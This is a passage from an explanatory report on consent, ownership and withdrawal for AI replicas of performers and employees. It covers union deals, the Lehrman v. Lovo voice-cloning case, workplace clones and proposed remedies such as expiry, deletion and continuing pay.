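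In November Equity and Pact announced a three-year offer, which the union recommended to its members. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) relays the details from the Guardian. Producers would need performers' permission for each project and would pay them when using their replicas. They would have to limit access to people with a legitimate business need, and during a strike they could not use a replica in ways that required consent. The access and strike terms closely match the American ones.

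Equity told members that the offer does not explicitly protect performances from being used to train AI, although Equity had sought a requirement for informed consent. The American union had met the same resistance. Neither EconoTimes nor *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) mentions a rule against rejecting performers who decline a scan.

As in the United States, members were voting on a package, which included a 24 per cent increase in minimum pay for the biggest films, 9 per cent for television, and at least 72 hours' notice for auditions that performers film themselves. Almost 8,000 members could vote until noon on 30 November. No result seems to have appeared by 5 December.

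Equity members approved a separate deal for Welsh-language television in June 2026. It requires prior informed consent for digitally recreating performers or reusing their performances.

Even a good agreement with Pact would not bind AI companies or anyone else who has no contract with Equity. British law gives people no general right over their own image, so in November the union also launched a petition for "personality rights" covering voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers* petition had 5,000 signatures by 25 November.

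### Actors who dub foreign films

The new American rule on dubbing with replicas gives the original actor control. In countries such as Germany and Italy, where local actors usually dub foreign films, those local actors lose the work when the original actor agrees to a replica.

A German voice actor who has dubbed the same American star for twenty years has no vote in SAG-AFTRA and no say in whether the star agrees to be dubbed by a replica. The star may prefer to be heard in their own voice, and would be paid for it. A union of dubbing actors could bargain with local studios over how much of the work must go to people, but it could not make the star refuse. This is the same complaint as the one about the *Fortnite* voice, except that the two groups of performers are in different countries and unions.

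### Better terms or a price for replacement

People who think bargaining is working can point out that the terms have improved each time. In 2026 the union tightened the film contract's rules on dubbing, licensed replicas and strikes without a work stoppage. Equity's members, who started from weaker protections, have an offer that borrows from the American contract. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that bargaining over real uses of synthetic performers will lay the groundwork for firmer rules in the next contract.

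The strike rule is probably the most important of these gains for consent, because it protects members' power to refuse together and, with it, the union's ability to win other terms later.

The less hopeful reading is that the contracts make producers pay for replacing performers but do little to let performers prevent it. Most of the improvements concern who may see or buy a replica once it exists, and what it earns. An actor who wants a part but not a replica is in much the same position as in 2023.

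Putting a price on replicas can still give a named performer some power to refuse if the replica earns the full daily rate. It gives much less to extras, or to anyone competing with a synthetic performer whose price depends on an arbitrator.

The next round may also be harder for the union than the last. The American contract runs until 30 June 2030, and software that makes passable replicas from a photograph will improve before then. In the meantime, the union can bargain over synthetic performers case by case, but it generally cannot strike over the contract. If producers need far fewer actors by 2030, a strike will also worry them less. But audiences may reject synthetic performers, which would leave the union stronger than it looks now.

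The most useful evidence would be what happens to performers who refuse. Suppose producers asked 1,000 performers for a scan after choosing them for a part, and 50 declined. If 45 of the 50 kept their parts, most could refuse without losing the job, whereas if only 5 did, refusing would usually mean losing it. The same count for performers asked before casting would show how much the timing of the request matters. If almost nobody declined, the figures would be hard to interpret, because performers might have agreed willingly or out of fear.

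To help test the other claim, the union could compare how many days human performers worked with how many days producers paid for replicas, separately for extras, day players and stars, and before and after July 2026. If human days held steady while replica days grew, replicas would be adding to performers' work. If human days fell by about as much as replica days rose, producers would be paying under the contracts to replace performers' work. The worst result for the union would be a fall in both and a rise in notices about synthetic performers, because producers would have no one left to ask for consent.

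SAG-AFTRA is better placed than anyone to collect these figures. It receives the notices about synthetic performers, it can demand records when it pursues a grievance, and its members could report refusals in confidence. If it published even yearly totals, members could use them to judge the replica terms when they next vote.

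## Whether workers can know what they sign and withdraw it

Most trainers, engineers and radio presenters have no union contract that requires an employer to describe how it will use a replica or to ask again before using it in a new way. If the company asks for their consent at all, they sign whatever terms it has written. Even an honest company could not tell them everything, because it does not know what the replica will be able to do in three years.

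### Agreeing to something that keeps improving

City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) reports that when a human resources specialist left a gaming company in Shandong, a province in eastern China, the company used her old chat logs, work documents and professional habits to build an AI system that does some of her work. The clone answers routine staff questions, drafts meeting invitations and makes spreadsheets. A colleague called it "a bit dumb". She had agreed to all this and found it "kind of fun". Ynetnews' *AI 'worker' cloned from real employee sparks backlash* reports that the company described the clone as an experiment, not yet practical for real work.

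Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone forced her, but she agreed to a weak tool. If the Shandong clone works like COLLEAGUE.SKILL, by giving an existing language model a text file about the person, the company can connect that file to a better model next year. The clone would then do more of her old job without the company collecting more data or asking her again.

Unlike a photograph, a replica is also unfinished when the person signs. Binker Cosen (2026), writing in *Illusions of Control* about replicas that consumers make of themselves, points out that a small amount of recording can produce an open-ended stream of new statements on subjects the person never discussed. Some tools update their source material every day, so permission an engineer gives in January could cover messages they write in June.

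The employer may also find a use for the replica that has nothing to do with the person's job. Lee (2025) reports in *'Tokenistic and backwards'* that the Australian Radio Network (ARN) broadcast a weekday hip-hop programme for about six months without telling listeners that its host, Thy, was AI. The name, photograph and voice belonged to a real employee. She worked in the finance department, according to radioinfo, and AI generated everything the host said.

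ARN said that the finance employee whose voice it cloned was "very much involved in this trial" but did not answer repeated questions about whether it had paid her. Teresa Lim, of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, doubted that the employee could make an informed decision, and added that a real host can refuse to read a script, while the company can make a voice clone say anything. Lim was guessing about what the employee knew, and the employee may have enjoyed taking part. But a finance worker knows less than a voice actor about what a voice is worth and which limits to ask for.

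The American replica laws would probably not have protected her either, because they cover only work that the person would otherwise have done in person, and she worked in finance and would not have presented a hip-hop show. A company that copies its trainer to make training videos therefore faces a stricter rule than one that uses a replica of its accountant to present a radio show.

Professionals can also end up disputing the limits of a written licence. Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the fashion model Francheska Pujols against the retailer Rainbow USA, which she alleges went beyond her licence for specified photographs and videos of herself. The dispute raises the question of when an authorised change to an image becomes a new picture that needs new permission. An employer with ten years of footage of a trainer could face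 the same question every time it edits a sentence in it.

### Undoing a copy

How far a company can undo a clone depends on how it built the clone. If the clone is a text file, or a program that searches the person's old messages, the company can disable it by deleting the file or the messages. But a text file is easy to copy, so someone would have to find every copy. If the company trained a small model on one person, as Richard Skellett did with his own meetings and documents, it can delete the model.

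A model trained on many workers' data is much harder to correct. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and each message changes many of the same weights as the others, so no part of the model holds only one person's contribution. The reliable way to remove that contribution is to train the model again without the person's data, which is expensive. Cheaper techniques, known as machine unlearning, are meant to cancel the person's influence, but proving that they worked is difficult.

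Caixin Global reports that Meta started recording its employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents in April 2026 to train AI agents, because Mark Zuckerberg wanted to "learn how smart people work". Employees called the company an "employee data extraction factory". If Meta pools the recordings, as seems likely, employees who leave can't expect it to remove theirs.

Binker Cosen finds similar limits in consumer products. Platforms that offer deletion typically delete the user's own replica, but it may be unclear whether the recordings still influence other models. Some users can withdraw permission to train on their data only by giving up the replica. They also have no way to check what the platform has done. Employees are worse off because the company usually controls the account and cuts off their access when they leave. The European right to withdraw consent and the narrower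 rights in the video game contract are useful only to someone who can find out whether the copy is still running.

Messages raise a further difficulty because they contain other people's words. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about building an AI impersonator from a private message archive, reports critics' objection that the other person in a conversation gets no notice and cannot opt out. The paper proposes that messaging platforms notify that person, respect their refusal for that conversation and let them revoke permission later.

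Workplace chat works the same way. An engineer who withdraws consent may get their own clone deleted, but half of the conversations used to build it remain in the archives of colleagues who agreed to be cloned. To respect the withdrawal, a company would have to search those archives too.

### Who owns the recordings and the copy

Under American copyright law, whatever an employee creates as part of the job normally belongs to the employer from the start. The company therefore owns its videos of the trainer, and the engineer's code, reports and work emails. Contractors usually keep the copyright in their work unless they sign it away. The company will normally treat a clone as its own confidential property too. An engineer who took a copy of their own clone to a new job could be sued for stealing trade secrets.

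Owning the material does not settle what the company may do with it. SAG-AFTRA, for example, distinguishes between owning a replica and having permission to use it. The British lawyer Clare Brennan places an employee clone somewhere between personal data, intellectual property and individual skill, according to Hunters Law's *Clare Brennan highlights the legal risks of AI digital twins* (2026). She advises employers to review their contracts and warns that employees may ask for safeguards or compensation.

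You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer cited in Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026), thinks companies can claim work products but cannot train AI on personal chat logs, emails or behavioural data without consent. Meng Zedong, also a lawyer, told China Daily that collecting a person's work records, emails and documents without consent is an abuse of personal information. In China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, Chen Tianhao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, says the subject falls in a grey zone between labour, intellectual property and digital governance law.

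The line between work product and personal traits is hard to apply to an ordinary email. A message explaining why a supplier is unreliable is work product, because the company paid someone to find that out. It also shows how its writer judges people and how bluntly they write.

### Voices used beyond the agreement

The most detailed court record of a copy allegedly exceeding what its subject agreed to concerns Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors who took work through Fiverr, a website where clients hire freelancers. In 2019 an anonymous client asked Sage for recordings. When she asked what they were for, the client said they were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. In 2020 another anonymous client told Lehrman that his recordings were for "research purposes only". He asked for two further assurances before sending anything. Sage received $400 and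 Lehrman received $1,200.

Both clients allegedly worked for Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software. In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated by a voice that sounded like Lehrman's. They allege that Lovo sold clones of their voices to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and that it played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side for investors. Lovo replied that its use of the voices was "fully permissioned".

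The company asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case. Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, took the actors' allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage, and allowed the following claims to continue:

- **Contract.** The messages could amount to a binding agreement limiting how Lovo used the recordings. The limits had no end date, so New York law required them in writing, but online messages could count as writing.
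- **Voice.** New York's Civil Rights Law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The judge held that this covers AI clones.
- **Copyright in one recording.** Sage could sue over Lovo's use of her original recording, but not over the clone. Copyright does not protect a voice, and a new recording that imitates an old one is not a copy of it.

Some of the actors' consumer protection claims also survived. The judge dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its software on the recordings, because the actors had not explained what training is or how it works. He let them try again, but the dismissal illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to explain a process when the evidence is inside a company's software.

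Lehrman and Sage nearly lost their voice claim because of a one-year filing limit. The year runs from first publication, even if the person has not yet discovered it, and Lovo had used the voices publicly for years. The judge let the claim proceed because software that continually makes new clips may restart the one-year period. A former trainer who discovered an old replica video might not have that argument unless the company was still making new ones.

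An employee would start with a weaker case than the freelancers. The company would own the copyright in the recordings. Clause A, the invented trainer's open-ended permission, might count as written consent. A training video shown only to staff might not count as advertising or trade. A manager's spoken promise that the recordings would always stay in-house might not meet New York's requirement that it be in writing.

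The law professor Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the ruling a reminder of the hazards of not contracting properly with people you don't employ. Companies can avoid these hazards by asking for narrow permission and keeping to it. Unfortunately, they can also largely avoid them by asking workers to permit every use when they are hired.

No court has decided whether the actors' allegations are true. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the judge paused the case in May 2026 after Lovo filed for bankruptcy, listing assets of about $245,000. The actors had first heard the podcast almost three years before the pause.

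Caixin reports on a Chinese video editor, under the pseudonym Li Yao, whose employer, rather than a client, cloned her voice without her consent. She had less evidence to take to court. She had worked on several voice-over projects, and nearly a year after she resigned, former colleagues told her they could still hear her voice in the company's advertisements. She now spends evenings scrolling through short videos to screenshot and report the advertisements, but new ones quickly replace those that are deleted.

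Radio presenters may also be exposed to voice cloning, since they have voices worth copying and large archives of recordings. An entertainment lawyer warns that their contracts rarely protect them from it (Coats, 2026, *Attorney Says Radio Contracts Have An AI Clone Problem*).

### Chen's "rights mirage"

Lehrman and Sage could at least base their claims on a voice. Yang Chen, a legal scholar at City University of Hong Kong, argues that someone whose way of working has been copied appears to have many legal protections but gets little control from any of them, which Chen calls a "rights mirage". For example, an American company might build a clone of an engineer from eight years of code reviews and messages, and keep it after the engineer leaves.

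According to Chen, privacy law regulates only narrow forms of intrusive collection. An employer that warns staff it monitors its own chat system and then reads their messages there has probably not intruded. Data protection law deals better with the real complaint, that the employer is using the messages for a new purpose, but Chen describes this law as fragmented and uneven. The United States has no general federal data protection statute. California lets employees of larger companies see their personal information and request its deletion, with exceptions, but most states do not.

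The employer usually owns the copyright in the engineer's code reviews. Even if the engineer owned it, copyright would protect the wording of the reviews, not the habits behind them. A clone that checked authentication first, as the engineer always did, and explained the problem in new words would probably not infringe.

Trade secret law gives a departing engineer no claim against a company that keeps using a copy of the engineer's skills. It does exempt an employee's general skill, knowledge and experience, so the company can't stop the engineer from using them elsewhere, but this exemption is only a defense against the company's claims.

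Courts have occasionally extended the right of publicity beyond a celebrity's name, face and voice. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement with a robot in a wig and gown beside a game board. But few people outside the company would recognise the engineer's manner. Oetken noted that New York courts have dismissed claims over fictional characters who merely shared some traits with a real person, and he distinguished those characters from Lovo's copying of a whole voice. A clone called "ReviewBot" that shares the engineer's impatience with sloppy code seems closer to those characters.

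Contract law could fill the gap if the engineer had negotiated a limit. Chen objects that contract law instead "converts structural inequality into formal consent". An engineer who signed clause A has signed away rights that the other laws did not clearly protect. A court might still find the clause unconscionable, but the engineer would have to sue to find out.

Chen's argument is strongest for an American office worker whose clone only writes text. European workers can object to the use of their data. Wang Tianyu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says that in China an AI-generated voice, image or even linguistic style may infringe personality rights if the public can recognise the person. China also limits employers to processing staff data necessary for managing human resources, though lawyers disagree about whether that allows clones of people who have left.

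But even a clear right may do little for someone who cannot prove that it was violated. "It is very hard to catch a company 'distilling' you," the Beijing lawyer Yu Zehui told Caixin. Few people win cases over AI copies there, and those who do are usually celebrities and often recover less than their legal costs.

### What employers already own

Employers can reasonably answer Chen that companies have always kept the solutions they pay engineers to find. A company can tell senior staff to write manuals and train their successors without asking for consent each time, and it can keep the manuals when those staff resign. On this view, a clone is a manual that answers questions. Bratt, who advises employers, lists the benefits of clones as keeping institutional knowledge, planning for succession and raising productivity.

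The argument works well for knowledge that a team shares. An engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle told Caixin that his team had put its collective experience and security rules into an AI tool that does the first check of new code. He described this as capturing what the team knows without "distilling a specific person". If each contributor could withdraw consent, one former employee might be able to remove a useful security check.

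The old arrangement works less well for a copy of one person's judgement. Under it, the company kept the documents and the worker kept the skill, so the company had to go on paying somebody to apply that skill. A clone lets the company keep some of that ability too. The worker still has the skill, but it may be worth less once a former employer can use it without them. Wang says that copying a worker's experience adds to the company's assets while potentially weakening the worker's future employability.

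Some employers also require workers to make the copy themselves. An internet company in Beijing told all staff in its core departments to feed records of their work and their experience to AI agents that could imitate how they worked, according to Workers' Daily's *My Work Experience Was Developed Into a Skill Package*. Most jobs include writing handover notes, but few people took a job expecting to train an imitation of themselves.

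COLLEAGUE.SKILL suggests a possible compromise, because it extracts how someone works separately from how they deal with people. An employer might keep the procedures but need consent to use the personality and the name. The Shandong clone could then answer questions about leave without introducing itself as a former employee. Its mistakes would also be less likely to damage that employee's reputation, one of the worries Ynetnews reports. The compromise would not help an engineer who fears being replaced, since the procedures alone may be enough to replace them.

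### What cloning might cost companies

Chen accepts that cloning may raise productivity in the short term, but predicts that workers will resist it, share less knowledge and invest less in their own skills. Chen also expects people to find it harder to change jobs, and innovation to slow because new ideas build on shared ones. These effects are in addition to the harm to workers' dignity and autonomy.

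An invented example shows how cloning could discourage workers from learning skills. An engineer considers learning to diagnose a rare fault, which would take evenings that the engineer values at $6,000. The skill would add $5,000 a year to their pay for four years, or $20,000 in total. If the company could clone the skill after one year and stop paying extra for it, the engineer would gain only $5,000 and would not learn it, so the company would have no skill to clone.

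A company could prevent this by promising to share the gains. But Chen doubts that companies will take the full loss into account, because some of it falls on other firms that might later have hired the engineer.

Clones can also have the opposite effect. Companies sometimes hesitate to train staff because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. If a clone keeps part of the skill in the company, training becomes a safer investment. It is unclear which effect is larger, and nobody seems to have measured either.

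The evidence that workers resist is suggestive at most. The tool for producing useless documents attracted a large audience, and another, called keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers hand over standard procedures while holding back their judgement. But people who view these tools don't necessarily use them. Caixin also interviewed a student intern who was supposed to write animation scripts but mostly taught an AI to write them, and who often found it faster to write them herself. The extra time spent teaching the AI may disappear once the system has learned.

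### Expiry, renewal, deletion and pay

Chen recommends notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation and collective governance rather than a ban on cloning. Experts quoted in the Chinese media suggest that employment contracts require employers to delete personal data, or that employers pay for separate consent to keep using it. Wang favours "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value their copied skills produce. How well each remedy would work depends on the kind of copy.

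| | Replica of a face or voice | Clone kept in a text file | Model trained on many workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The company can switch it off, but finished videos need their own date | The company must delete every copy of the file | The company must retire the whole model |
| Consent for each use | Practical for each script or campaign | Practical only for each type of task | Impractical, since any answer may draw on everyone |
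| Deletion on departure | Must cover the footage as well as the replica | May leave colleagues' records of the same conversations | Requires retraining |
| Continuing pay | A fee for each video or minute | A fee for each question or month | No reliable measure of one worker's share |

With an expiry date, the worker doesn't have to notice a problem or complain about it, because the company has to come back, say what the improved software can now do, and ask again. The term should be short. The ten years allowed by the NO FAKES bill would have covered the whole period in which voice cloning went from a novelty to a cheap subscription. But if the trainer still works there at renewal, the original pressure would return, and the company could make renewal a yearly formality.

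Workers are best informed when the employer asks before each use, but the requests soon become tiresome. Microsoft's agent for its own staff answered more questions in an hour than anyone could approve one by one. Workers could instead give a clone permission for types of task, such as reviewing code but not assessing colleagues. For a replica like ARN's radio host, the employee could read each week's scripts, but a host that improvises would need a list of forbidden subjects and some way to stop the broadcast.

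Deleting the copy when a worker leaves would address Li Yao's complaint most directly, but employers would resist this most strongly because they mainly want clones of staff who leave. Workers would also need proof of deletion. The company could sign a statement that it had deleted the copy and agree to a fixed payment if that turned out to be false, and the software supplier could confirm when anyone last used the copy. Without a check like this, former employees would have to search for their own voices, as Li does.

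Continuing pay makes a company consider how much it uses the replica. Suppose the trainer leaves, and the company uses the replica to make thirty videos the next year, paying $200 for each. The trainer would receive $6,000 that year and keep earning for as long as the company used the replica. Clause C instead pays four weeks' salary once for permanent rights. The trainer would need a usage report to check the payment, like the one game companies must send performers. Continuing pay doesn't help a worker who objects to the replica at any price.

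Deletion and pay would work better together. A company could be required to delete the copy when the worker leaves unless the worker then agreed to license it for a fixed term and a fee. By that point the worker no longer depends on the company for wages and can negotiate more like the voiceover artist who rents out her voice. The worker may still need a reference. The company could also make severance pay depend on agreeing to the licence, so the rule would have to keep the licence out of the severance agreement. A company that wanted to keep an engineer's clone would then have to offer a fee the engineer would accept.
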